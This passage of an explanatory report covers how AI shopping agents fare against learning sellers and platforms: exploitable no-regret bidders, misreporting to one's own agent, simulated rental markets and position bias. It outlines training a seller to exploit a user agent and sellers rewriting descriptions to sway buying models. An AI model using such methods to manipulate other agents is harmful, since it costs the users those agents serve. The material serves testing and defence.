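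Suppose there are 1,200 rounds. The agent can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. For the first 600 rounds the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids 1, and for the last 600 it charges the full price of 1. The agent keeps a separate score for the high bid at each value:

| Value | Score of the high bid after 600 rounds | Change with each purchase at a price of 1 | When the agent stops buying |
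|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75 | −3/4 | Round 800 |
| 1/2 | 75 | −1/2 | Round 1,200 |
| 1 | 150 | 0 | Never |

In rounds 601 to 800 the agent buys every time, and the seller earns 200. After that the agent buys only when the value is 1/2 or 1, which is half the time, and the seller earns another 200. The total of 400 is a third more than the 300 the seller would have earned at any of the three fixed prices.

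The agent has paid 1 for an item worth less than that 250 times, yet it has no regret. At values of 1/4 and 1/2, its gains and losses cancel out, so it has done as well as it would have by never bidding. At a value of 1, it has done as well as it would have by always bidding high.

With more bidding options, the seller can take nearly the whole 600. Each option is very good for the buyer at first and very bad later, and the seller times the changes so that the agent always buys but ends up with almost nothing. The seller can fix the schedule in advance, and it works for any distribution of values.

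The simpler scheme isn't always worse for the user than a fixed price. It leaves her with 150, while fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which all earn the seller the same amount, would leave her with 300, 150 and nothing respectively. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer can ever benefit from using an exploitable learning rule.

### Which agents can resist

The scheme requires an unusual auction, in which an agent must consider bids far above the item's value to guarantee low regret. In ordinary auction formats, bidding above your value never helps. Software that blocks bids above the user's value would therefore prevent the worst losses.

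It wouldn't prevent all of them. Suppose the seller accepts only bids of at least 1/2 for the first 400 rounds, then lowers the minimum to 1/4, and winners pay what they bid. When the value is 1, the agent could save 1/4 on every purchase after round 400 by bidding 1/4. But the bid of 1/2 has already built up a higher score, and the lower bid doesn't catch up until the last round. The seller earns 350 in total, including 50 from this overpayment. Braverman and colleagues prove that a falling minimum of this kind, which looks much like an ordinary shop markdown, is the best a seller can do against a mean-based buyer that never overbids.

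A better learning rule removes the seller's advantage. In the first scheme, the agent with a value of 1/2 would have done better to play as it would have with a value of 1/4 and stop at round 800. It would then have kept a gain of 50 instead of losing it all, and the seller would have earned 300, no more than with a fixed price. Braverman and colleagues construct a learning rule that has low regret against both every fixed bid and the way the agent would have played with any lower value. No seller can earn appreciably more from such an agent than by charging the best fixed price, though the agent still can't force that price down.

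Competition between buyers doesn't remove the problem. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. The seller has to find out who values the item most in each round and still take almost all of that value. Each phase of the selling process begins with an ordinary auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The seller then adds surcharges until the buyers' average gain is close to zero. Cai and colleagues call their auction fairly impractical and don't intend it as a guide for sellers. If the buyers never overbid, the best auction is unknown, and lowering the minimum bid isn't always optimal.

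These results concern simple learning programs, and a language model that remembers past purchases may behave differently. An agent's maker can test this by having one shop offer the agent 20 bargains, then raising that shop's price above its rivals' and counting how many more purchases the agent makes there before it switches. The maker can then repeat the test with the agent's memory turned off and compare the counts.

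### Misleading a seller that learns

A seller algorithm that learns which prices to charge has the same weakness. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, consider a buyer who refuses every price above a very low one. A no-regret pricing program learns that higher prices earn nothing and soon offers the low one. It has no regret, because the low price was the best one against a buyer who behaved that way. A program with smaller regret drops to the low price even sooner.

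Amin and colleagues propose "strategic regret", which measures how far the seller's revenue falls short of what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. Whether a seller can keep this regret low depends on how patient the buyer is.

Their simplest pricing rule starts high, cuts the price by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after each purchase. Suppose coffee is worth $20 a week to a user for 100 weeks, the price starts at $20, and each refusal lowers it by 10%. If she cares about every week equally, her agent should refuse for 21 weeks and then buy at $2.19 for the remaining 79. If each week matters to her only 80% as much as the week before, it should refuse for four weeks and then buy at $13.12.

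Valuing later gains less is called discounting. Amin and colleagues add up the weights that the buyer puts on all the rounds and call the sum her horizon. It is 100 for the patient coffee drinker and about 5 for the impatient one. They prove that, when values are between 0 and 1, any pricing algorithm will have strategic regret of at least a twelfth of the horizon against some buyer. If the buyer doesn't discount, no algorithm can keep the seller's loss from growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

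A seller can discourage deception by testing different prices for longer before it settles on one, because the buyer then has to give up a larger number of worthwhile purchases to create a false impression.

A user who buys shoes once a year can't gain by refusing a high price, because by the time the price falls she has gone without the shoes. A popular agent could refuse on behalf of all its users, but those who went without early on would lose out so that others could get discounts.

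### Misleading one's own agent

Users may have a reason to mislead their own agents, even though those agents are trying to help them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who each enter private facts into a no-regret agent, which then plays repeatedly against other people's agents. Misleading the agent may help because it only learns to respond well to what the other agents do, and doesn't account for how its own behaviour changes theirs.

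In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their combined output, and each firm pays 1/2 for every unit it produces.

| Cost reported by firm 1 | Cost reported by firm 2 | Market price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (true) | 1/2 (true) | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 (true) | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

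When firm 1 understates its cost to its agent, the agent produces more than it would if it knew the true cost. The other agent learns to produce less, and firm 1's profit rises. But both firms have this incentive, and when both understate their costs, each earns less than if both had told the truth. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, misreporting leaves both players better off. They also report that the usual advice about auctions reverses when learning agents do the bidding. Users do best by telling their agents the truth when winners pay their own bids, but gain from misreporting when winners pay the second-highest bid, the format economists usually recommend because it rewards honest bidding.

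The obvious way for a shopper to lie to her agent is to say that shoes worth $120 to her are worth only $100. This may help if the seller algorithm learns from refusals and lowers its offer. If the shop instead keeps its posted price at $110, she misses a purchase that would have left her $10 better off. With an agent that already takes sellers' responses into account, she wouldn't have to guess which case applies.

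### Refusing good deals to get better ones

If an agent buys whenever the product is worth more than the price, a monopoly seller has no reason to charge less than the most profitable price. Ichihashi and Smolin (2025), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, derive the agent's best rule for the user when the seller knows that rule before setting a price. In their model, the agent can judge the product's value, only the seller knows its cost, and the user buys only what the agent recommends.

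Suppose values and costs are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $200. The agent's best rule is then to buy only when the value is at least four times the price, minus $200. At a price of $90, the agent buys only shoes worth at least $160. It never pays more than $100.

Under the ordinary rule, a seller whose shoes cost $40 would charge $120. Against the committed agent, it charges $70, and every other seller with a cost below $100 also charges $50 less. Ichihashi and Smolin's formulas imply that the user's expected gain doubles from $8.33 to $16.67 while the seller's halves from $16.67 to $8.33, so the expected total stays at $25.

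The rule nevertheless makes decisions that look like mistakes. If shoes cost the shop $120 and are worth $180 to the user, the ordinary rule would let her buy them for $160 and gain $20. The committed agent refuses, and the $60 surplus is lost. At low prices, the agent sometimes buys shoes for more than they are worth to her, such as paying $60 for a pair she values at $45. This rewards the seller for its low price, but a user who saw only that purchase would probably think her agent was broken.

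For general distributions, the purchase goes ahead only if the value is at least c + F(c)/f(c), where c is the seller's cost, F(c) is the probability that the cost is no higher than c, and f(c) is the density at c. In the uniform case, this threshold is twice the cost.

Commitment can also protect users whose private information has leaked. If the seller learns exactly what the shoes are worth to the user, an agent with the ordinary rule pays her full value. The committed agent refuses any price above half her value. Sellers whose costs are below that price then charge it, and her expected gain is still $16.67. Ichihashi and Smolin prove that such leaks leave the average price, the buyer's expected gain and the seller's profit unchanged, provided the agent adapts its rule to what the seller knows. Users with high values pay more, though, and those with low values pay less. Leaks also leave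 the averages unchanged when several sellers compete.

The simplest version of the rule is too fragile to use. If everyone knows that the shoes cost the seller $80, the agent can refuse every price except $80 and take the whole surplus. But if the seller's cost rises to $80.01, all trade stops.

### When refusal only loses the purchase

Refusing offers lowers a price only if the seller knows about the refusal in advance and has a reason to respond. One user's agent may be enough to lower her price when the seller personalises offers, because the agent's rule for refusing determines which offer to her is most profitable. But if everyone pays the same price, the effect depends on how many customers refuse.

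Suppose a shop has 100 potential customers for shoes that cost it $80. Customers with agents value the shoes at $120, and the rest value them at $110. Every agent refuses to pay more than $95. If 40 customers have agents, the shop earns $1,800 by charging $110 and selling only to the other 60, compared with $1,500 by charging $95 and selling to everyone. It keeps the price at $110, and each customer with an agent misses out on a $10 gain because the agent refuses to buy. If 60 customers have agents, charging $110 earns only $1,200, so the shop lowers its price to $95 and each customer with an agent gains $25.

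The seller also has to believe the refusal is final. If a user can see the rejected offer and press "buy anyway", a shop may hold out for the higher price. Ichihashi and Smolin find that this override sometimes does no harm. In their uniform example, a user who knows nothing else about the shoes infers from the agent's refusal that they probably aren't worth the price. Someone who already knows she wants a particular pair won't make that inference.

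A seller has less reason to offer an agent a discount if the agent may take the offer and keep searching. Kuno (2026), in *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, studies a Japanese online market where people buy from each other and buyers can keep looking for other sellers while they negotiate, which limits their commitment to completing the deal.

Refusing a price can also be worthwhile when the seller ignores the refusal, because the price may fall anyway. *Strategic Buying Agents* (Fu and Hu, 2026) studies when an agent should buy within a limited period if prices change whatever the agent does. The best rule is to buy when the price falls below a threshold that depends on the time left. As a simplified example, suppose the user values the item at $120 and each day brings a new price, equally likely to be anywhere between $80 and $120. On the last day the agent should accept any price,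 and expects to pay $100 on average. It should therefore accept at most $100 the day before, and at most $95 the day before that.

Fu and Hu also cover agents that must learn how prices vary, or that know only the highest and lowest possible prices. They tested their rules on 48,933 price observations for 367 Amazon products. Language models did better when they chose one of these rules and set its inputs than when they decided directly whether to buy or wait. Because past prices can't react to the agents, the test doesn't show what happens when a seller learns the threshold or the deadline. A seller that knows the agent will accept anything on the last day can keep its price high until then.

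### Training an opponent against the agent

Most tests of language-model negotiators use opponents that don't adapt to the agent. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), for example, placed nine language models in markets with rule-based, optimising and learned negotiators, but the opposing programs came from a fixed set of four. An agent can do well against all four and still have a weakness that an opponent trying to exploit it would find.

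Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closer to the test that is needed, but with the roles reversed. They trained a buyer against an unchanging seller, using the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for both. The training set contained 802 real products. When a deal was possible, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus:

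(buyer's budget − price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost).

A failed negotiation scored zero, and offering more than the budget scored −1. At first the buyer's opening offers were close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, and for a while many negotiations ended without a deal. It then learned to persuade the seller, and eventually captured more surplus than leading models over ten times its size.

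The trained buyer also did well against stronger sellers that it hadn't faced in training, so it had learned to bargain better in general, in addition to any tricks that worked on the seller it trained against. A related study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applies this kind of training to markets with several buyers.

The experiment probably understates what a hostile opponent could do, because the software intercepted any seller message that broke the seller's cost limit. That made sense for teaching honest bargaining, but an attacker would look for such failures.

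An agent's maker can adapt the method as follows:

1. Fix the version of the user agent, including its memory and its way of learning, and choose products with known values and costs.
2. Run it against a seller that charges the most profitable fixed price, and record the user's total surplus. If several prices are equally profitable, report the result for each.
3. Train a seller algorithm against the agent, rewarding it for profit over a long series of purchases. With a reward for each sale alone, the seller would never learn to offer early bargains that pay off later. Reset the agent's memory before each new series.
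4. Test the trained seller on new products. The surplus lost is the user's surplus in step 2 minus her surplus now, counting failed deals as zero.
5. Run the same seller against other agents. If they lose just as much, the seller has become a better bargainer in general. If only the original agent loses heavily, its own learning rule or habits are probably to blame.

The report should also include the seller's extra profit, the share of worthwhile deals completed, and how often the agent broke its limits. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) shows why the report should include both the share of surplus and the share of deals. In 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, the most successful model opened far from its own limit and then conceded enough to close. It got the highest share of the surplus and completed the most deals, so tough bargaining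 doesn't always lose sales.

Two additions would cover the other weaknesses. To see whether users gain by lying to their agent, the maker can tell it 80%, 90% or 110% of the true value and calculate the results at the true value. To see whether the agent bluffs sensibly, the maker can vary how much each side loses from delay. Liang and Xu had another model classify their language-model buyers' statements and reasoning at each turn. Buyers expecting high demand sometimes posed as buyers expecting low demand, as economic theory predicts, but they didn't adjust this bluffing to how patient the two sides were.

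The measured loss is only a lower limit, because a longer or better training run might find a more profitable strategy. The maker should therefore train several sellers independently and plot the agent's losses against the amount of training. If the losses are still rising when the computing budget runs out, the agent hasn't passed the test.

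## Measuring who keeps the savings once sellers respond

When one user gets a better agent, shops don't notice, so prices stay the same and she keeps whatever the agent saves her. But once a million users have the same agent, shops lose enough revenue to react. They can raise list prices, move charges to places the agent doesn't check, or make the agent's job harder. A trial with a few hundred users in a large market measures the savings before shops react, so it tends to overstate what users will keep. It also can't detect a price rise for people who shop without an agent.

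### What agents save at unchanged prices

The available field evidence concerns drip pricing, in which a shop reveals mandatory fees only late in the purchase. On the ticket website StubHub, people spent about 21% more when the fees came last, according to Foy (2021), in *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees*. Late fees led them to buy more tickets and better ones. *Price Salience and Product Choice* found that sellers adapted too, listing higher-quality tickets when fees were harder to see.

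Software that checks the total price can prevent much of this overspending. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 1,608 people bought gift cards. Fees disclosed late in the purchase raised the average price of identical cards by about 10%. An automated assistant that pointed out a cheaper identical card made overpayment 63% less common. When buyers had the assistant, a seller would have earned more by showing the full price from the start.

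The researchers set the prices in that experiment, so it couldn't reveal how high the full price would be if sellers chose it themselves.

### When one customer's saving is another's expense

When some customers pay a hidden charge and others know how to avoid it, income from the charge can keep the advertised price low, even below cost, so the customers who pay it cross-subsidize those who don't. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of printer ink in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, notes that economists usually reserve the term "cross-subsidy" for cases where some customers pay less than it costs to serve them while sales to others are profitable.

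A hypothetical rental company spends $80 a day on each car. It advertises a daily rate of $70 and adds a $20 package, which costs it nothing to provide and which customers can cancel online. Half of them cancel, so the company takes in $80 on average and breaks even. Then half of the customers who used to pay for the package get an agent that cancels it.

| Customers | Share | Before agents | With agents, same rate | With agents, new rate |
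|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel without help | 50% | $70 | $70 | $75 |
| Have an agent that cancels | 25% | $90 | $70 | $75 |
| Still pay for the package | 25% | $90 | $90 | $95 |
| Average | | $80 | $75 | $80 |

A trial at the old rate would measure a saving of $20 for each agent user. Once the company raises its rate to cover its costs, each agent user saves $15 and every other customer pays $5 more, so customers as a group pay the same as before.

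A rival could offer a rate of $80 with no extras, but to win over the customers paying $90, it would have to explain that the package is optional. Once they understood that, they would do better to stay with their current seller, cancel the package and pay $70. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and find that hidden charges can survive even in highly competitive markets. If every customer had an agent, the charge would earn nothing and the rate would be $80.

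Armstrong and Vickers (2012), in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, contrast markets where careful customers gain at the expense of careless ones with markets where careless customers benefit from the presence of careful ones. An agent that compares total prices can push down the price everyone pays, but one that only avoids a fee leaves the seller with lost revenue to make up.

### The same market with frozen and adaptive sellers

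Huang and Xiao simulated a car rental market of this kind, with language models playing the renters, their agents and the sellers. Six sellers charged about $70 a day for cars that cost them $80, and made up the difference with two fees. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by stopping for fuel themselves. The other was an add-on of up to $12, selected by default, which an agent could cancel online.

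Their procedure is a good model for testing other markets:

1. They measured how the simulated renters and agents behaved, fed those figures into a simpler market of rule-following programs, and recorded its forecast before the main runs.
2. They ran each market for eight periods without agents and saved its state.
3. They continued the saved market in several copies. In some, nobody got an agent; in others, half of the 200 renters did. Frozen sellers kept their saved prices and fees, while adaptive sellers could change them. The copies shared the same renters and random events, so any difference came from the agents or the sellers.
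4. They kept a tenth of the renters without an agent in every copy, to measure the effect on people who shop for themselves.
5. They compared spending in the last eight of 24 further periods.

Agents that could cancel the add-on saved their users $13.7 per renter-day when sellers were frozen and $8.7, give or take $1.4, when sellers adapted. Testing only with frozen sellers would have overstated the lasting benefit by more than half.

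Lower bills account for $5.0 of the $8.7, and the other $3.7 came from completing rentals. Without an agent, renters ended about 15% of days without a car, which cost them $120 in taxis. Agents almost eliminated these failures, and sellers could do little to take that gain back.

| Per renter-day, with adaptive sellers | Forecast | Result in 30 markets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent users' saving | $5.6 | $8.7 |
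| Rise in the daily rate | $9.6 | $4.4 |
| Share of lost fee revenue that sellers recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Extra spending by renters without agents | $3.6 | $0.4 |

The forecast got the direction of the sellers' response right but overstated its size. Renters without agents paid a higher daily rate, but sellers cut their fees, sometimes to zero, which roughly cancelled out the increase. The range for these renters' extra spending is −$0.6 to $1.3, so they could still have paid slightly more overall.

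The estimate for people without agents depended heavily on the number of markets simulated. In the first ten markets, they appeared to pay $1.7 more, but in the next twenty they appeared to pay $0.3 less. Two runs of the same market with nothing changed could differ by about $2.6, so a single simulated market would have been weak evidence about this group, however many purchases it contained.

### How sellers' habits change the result

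Huang and Xiao also compared seven versions of the market, and the effect on renters without agents depended on how sellers set their fees. In the rule-following market used for the forecast, where fees started high, these renters paid $3.6 more. They paid $4.7 less when a second family of language models played every role, a version in which fees were already low before agents arrived. In the other five versions, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

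Replacing only the sellers' language model changed how often they charged fees. Once agents arrived, sellers charged no fees about 19% of the time with the original model and 87% of the time with the replacement. A market operator therefore can't assume that results from testing one seller algorithm will hold for the rest.

In six markets, the researchers instead let a pricing program set the fees and told the sellers so in advance. Fees then disappeared 89% of the time. The measured saving from having an agent fell from $10.4 to $5.1, because renters in the copies without agents paid $1.5 less than under the old arrangement and agent users paid $3.8 more. A smaller saving can therefore mean that agents are doing less for their users, that shopping without one has become cheaper, or both, so it helps to report what each group pays as well as the difference.

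Sellers in the simulation couldn't tell which renters had agents. Real sellers sometimes can, and they might drop the fees for customers with agents while keeping them for people who shop without one. The small effect that the simulation found on people without agents doesn't apply to that case.

### Obstruction

A seller can also take back the savings without changing any price. In Huang and Xiao's preliminary measurements, unaided renters cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals, although they read the terms on 82.5% of days. An agent that could cancel for them raised timely cancellation to 97% of rentals, and one that only gave advice raised it to 93%. When the seller accepted cancellations only by phone, timely cancellation fell to 13% even with the agent.

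Few sellers used such obstacles in the main simulation. On average, more than five of the six sellers qualified for a transparency badge, which required them to list both fees and leave cancellation open. The $8.7 saving therefore comes from a fairly cooperative market. In a version where the renters didn't read the terms, about half the sellers obstructed cancellation.

Anyone testing a real market should count a blocked or abandoned cancellation as a saving of zero, just like a failed purchase. Otherwise, the most obstructive sellers will drop out of the sample.

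### How far simulated renters resemble people

Huang and Xiao decided in advance how much simulated renters could read and still count as realistic. The renters exceeded that limit, opening the small print hundreds of times as often as real shoppers, of whom 0.1% to 1% open a software licence. The researchers went ahead under a fallback plan and limited their claims to people who read the terms but fail to act on them.

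This matters for the $0.4 result because people who never read the terms give sellers more reason to keep fees high, and people without agents would then have more to lose.

The failure to book a car may also be a quirk of the language model, so the $3.7 gain from completed rentals might be much smaller for people. Prices were still moving by about $2 per period when the runs ended, so the results describe a market that was still adjusting. The dollar amounts shouldn't be applied to real rentals. The gap between frozen and adaptive sellers is more likely to appear elsewhere, because any seller that depends on fees will try to replace the ones it loses.

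### Better choices from worse offers

Tests of shopping agents often report how frequently the agent picks the best offer, which can be misleading even at fixed prices. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) gives the example of three options worth 100, 99 and 0 to the user. An agent that picks the best option 90% of the time and the worst otherwise gets the user 90 on average, while one that picks the best 80% of the time and the second-best otherwise gets the user 99.8.

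When sellers can respond, the agent's mistakes cause a further problem by affecting which offers are profitable. Ning studied two sellers of an invented subscription. Each could add a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units and describe the same charges in one of three ways, some harder to follow than others. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, acted as the buyer in 48 scenarios and faced all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices.

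The buyer got one of two kinds of help. In the calculator version, the model wrote a formula for each total price, and ordinary software calculated the totals and chose the better offer. In the disclosure version, the model received the correct totals but made the choice itself. On average across all 81 combinations, the calculator version chose the better offer 84% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the disclosure version. The calculator version's mistakes also cost less on average.

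Ning then worked out which combinations of offers were stable, meaning that neither seller would earn more by changing only its own offer. Both sellers added a markup of 4 against the calculator version and no markup against the disclosure version. In the stable outcome that was worst for the buyer, consumer surplus was 32.9 units with the calculator and 53.1 with disclosure.

One scenario helps explain how the more accurate buyer could do worse. The first offer was worth 288 to the buyer and cost 166.8, while the second was worth 348 and cost 288. The model's formulas left out some charges and gave cost estimates of 129 and 162. The second offer therefore appeared to gain the buyer 186, compared with 159 for the first, so the software chose it. The buyer actually gained 60 instead of the 121.2 available from the first offer. If a formula misses a charge, the seller can raise that charge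 without losing the sale.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. In a subset of 12 scenarios, a buyer with a much larger reasoning allowance but no special help made the best choice 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the calculator version. But the first buyer's worst lasting outcome was a loss of 4.3 units, while the calculator version's was a gain of 18.1.

Of consumers' 20.1-unit advantage from disclosure, 14.5 units came from lower seller profits and 5.6 from higher total surplus. The ranking is uncertain, because the difference ranged from −13.3 to 33.8 when Ning redrew the scenarios and recalculated the sellers' choices. No sellers adapted over time, and the disclosure version got its correct totals for free. These results don't justify choosing disclosure over a calculator in general, but they are a reason to test an agent on the offers sellers would make to it as well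 as on a fixed list.

### Rankings and descriptions

Many purchases also involve a platform that decides the order in which agents see the offers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed eight products in random positions to three models available that year, and all three favoured the top row. The researchers also had a seller's agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the buying models. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, although the gain was clear in only a quarter of the experiments.

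Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what could happen if a platform and its sellers both learned to exploit such biases. Six sellers offered products of different quality at fixed prices. The platform could rank the products by quality, by how much their sellers paid, or by a mixture of the two, and could award badges. Sellers could pay for a better position and tailor their descriptions. A formula with built-in preferences for high positions, badges and tailored descriptions stood in for the user agent. The platform and the sellers each learned from their own profits, without communicating.

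| Who learned | Change in users' surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers acting alone made users better off, because sellers of better products earned more per sale and could spend more on descriptions, while the platform still ranked by quality. Once the platform gave weight to payments in its ranking, sellers of poor products could buy the positions that the agent favoured, which were also where a tailored description worked best. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", although it involves no agreement to keep prices high. Prices in the simulation never changed, and users lost because they got worse products.

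Total welfare fell by 24.6%. Users and sellers together lost 0.182 units per purchase, while the platform gained 0.027. Part of the fall comes from the model's accounting, in which the platform receives half of what the winning seller pays for its position and the other half is lost. If somebody received that other half, the fall would be about 20%.

When the agent judged products only by quality and price, users' surplus stayed about the same even when everyone learned, and the extra harm from combining the two strategies shrank from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. With only position bias switched off, users still lost 13.6%, so removing it eliminates roughly two-thirds of the harm. Affonso estimates nearly 80%, based on the 29.4% loss that position bias causes on its own.

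Affonso assumes that agents choose from the top half of the page 77% of the time, which matches Claude Sonnet 4, but Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply about 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those researchers also found that column bias varied between models, and that an update to Gemini moved its bias from the bottom row to the top. A platform would have to relearn an agent's biases after each such change, though that may not take long, since the simulated platform and sellers needed only a few thousand purchases. Even with a third of the assumed position bias, users lost 24.8%.

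Telling the models to ignore position made little difference in Allouah and colleagues' tests. An agent's maker could instead have software collect the offers and shuffle them before the model compares them, so that paying for a higher place on the list would no longer influence the choice. Shuffling wouldn't help if the platform left the best offers off the list. Platforms can help by keeping quality in the ranking. When Affonso fixed the weight on payments at two-thirds or less, the sellers' learning still benefited users. When payments alone determined the ranking, the learning left users 69% worse off. The simulation tested no weights in between, so it's unclear how much weight payments can have before users start to lose.

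### When better search leads to higher prices

An agent can make search faster, or make it more informative by checking things the user couldn't check before. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) found in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* that these two improvements can have opposite effects on consumers once sellers choose their prices. In their model, consumers learn from earlier consumers' experiences, so later consumers may never try a seller with a poor early record.

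Lower search costs never reduce consumer surplus or total welfare in the model if the sellers still under consideration are all equally good. Users spend less on searching and overlook fewer good sellers. But if the number of good sellers is unchanged, their combined revenue rises or stays the same, so sellers can get part of the benefit.

More informative search can leave users worse off because it reduces the number of sellers who seem suitable. As a simplified example, two companies sell online language courses that cost nothing to supply. A suitable course is worth $100 to the user and an unsuitable one is worth nothing. She can check a course's level for free, and each course has a 90% chance of passing this check. Half of the courses that pass don't suit her, so a course that passes is worth $50 on average.

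Each company could charge $50 and sell only when its own course passed and the other's didn't, which happens 9% of the time. That would earn $4.50 on average, and competition keeps each company's expected revenue at that level. If an agent finds out before the purchase whether a course suits the buyer, each course passes only 45% of the time, but one that passes is worth the full $100. A company then has the only suitable course 24.75% of the time, so its expected revenue rises to $24.75.

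| Average per user | Checks the level only | Checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Total surplus | $49.50 | $69.75 |
| Both companies' revenue | $9.00 | $49.50 |
| User's gain | $40.50 | $20.25 |

The agent prevents bad purchases and increases total surplus by $20.25, but the user's gain halves. With many more sellers, she would usually have several suitable courses to choose from, and this effect would weaken. A detailed check is therefore most likely to leave the user worse off when there are few sellers or her needs are unusual.

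Prices also depend on whether the AI or the user makes the final choice. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model three products of high, middle and low quality. Without AI, users see only the two that a platform sells. An assistant picks the best two of all three for each user, who then chooses between them. An agent chooses for the user and needs only her approval. Each product has the same price for everyone.

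If the platform sells the high- and low-quality products, the assistant lowers both prices because it adds a middle option that competes with each. If the platform sells the high- and middle-quality products, the assistant can raise both prices. The middle seller would have to cut its price for everyone to win customers who care little about quality, and it may prefer to earn more from those who care a lot. An agent can also raise prices in this second case by weighing quality fully. People choosing for themselves may give too little weight to differences in quality, which forces sellers to compete on price, and the agent removes some of that pressure.

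An assistant with a perfectly accurate ranking can still lead a user to a worse choice. In a model by Guo and colleagues, people give too much weight to whichever attribute differs by the larger proportion between the two products they are comparing. For example, a user compares a $140 coffee machine worth $200 to her with a $65 one worth $80. The quality difference stands out, so she buys the better machine and gains $60. An assistant later shows her the same machine at $135 next to one that costs $105 and is worth $160 to her. Now the price difference stands out. If she buys the cheaper machine, she gains $55, but she would have gained $65 from the better one. Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox" and note that users as a group can still gain when it happens to some of them.

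Both models are purely theoretical, so they are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting prices. An agent's maker who adds a more thorough check should measure whether users pay more for the products that pass it. If an assistant offers a shortlist, its maker can compare what users gain from their own choice with what they would have gained from the top-ranked product.

### Running the test in a real market

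Experimenters can't keep real sellers from responding to agents, and giving agents to randomly chosen customers within one market isn't enough to measure that response. Customers with and without agents would face the same sellers, so a price rise would affect both groups and wouldn't show up in the difference between them.

The experimenter has to randomise whole markets instead. A rental platform in 40 cities could pick 20 at random, offer agents to half of its customers there, and offer none in the other 20. In every city, it would choose in advance a group of customers who won't be offered an agent, and compare that group's spending between the two sets of cities. The agent users' savings in the first few days, before sellers have reacted, would approximate their savings if sellers never reacted. Their savings six months later would show how much remains. Companies that set one national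 price would spread the effect to the comparison cities, so the platform should analyse those companies separately.

The platform should also calculate beforehand the smallest effect it could detect. If the change in average spending varies between cities for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $3, the comparison would be accurate to within about $1.90. It could then detect the $3.6 burden in Huang and Xiao's forecast, but not the $0.4 burden in their simulation.

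## Checking whether prices settle, and at what level

Prices in Huang and Xiao's simulated rental market hadn't settled when the runs ended. Whether such a market has "converged" depends on which of three things the word means:

- Prices stop moving.
- Prices keep moving, but their average settles.
- Prices reach the competitive level, which is what sellers would charge if each set its price once, independently, to earn as much as it could. When shops sell identical products and everyone buys from the cheapest, this is close to the cost of supplying them.

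Prices can stop moving at a monopoly level, or average out at the competitive level without ever staying there.

### Two rules that fed on each other

In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes his lab's attempt to buy an out-of-print textbook in 2011. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1.7 million. Once a day, one seller of a new copy set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen suspects that this second seller didn't have the book and would have bought it from the first if anyone had ordered it.

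0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day, peaking at $23,698,655.93. The next day one seller dropped its price to $106.23, and the other soon cut its price to $134.97. At 27% a day, a price takes 51 days to climb from $134.97 to that peak.

If shop A charges a times B's price and B charges b times A's, each round of changes multiplies both prices by ab. Prices rise without limit if ab is above 1, and fall until they hit a floor if it is below 1. Two shops that undercut each other by 2% at a time go from $120 to a floor of $80 in 21 price changes, and without a floor they could undercut each other into bankruptcy.

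Most pricing rules also include something that doesn't depend on the rival, such as a cost. Suppose each shop charges $45 plus half its rival's price. If one starts at $100, the next prices are $95, $92.50 and $91.25, and they settle at $90. For the rules

p(A) = c + a·p(B) and p(B) = d + b·p(A),

with a and b positive, prices settle if ab is below 1, and A's price ends up at (c + ad)/(1 − ab). With more than two sellers, prices are sure to settle if no seller's rule adds as much as a dollar when all its rivals raise their prices by a dollar. (The exact condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of responses is below 1.)

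### Price wars that start again

Rules that choose the most profitable reply can keep prices moving forever. IBM researchers studied this in the late 1990s, when Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald foresaw an economy with billions of software agents in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*. In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart (1999) modelled shoppers' price-comparison programs and simulated sellers' pricing programs.

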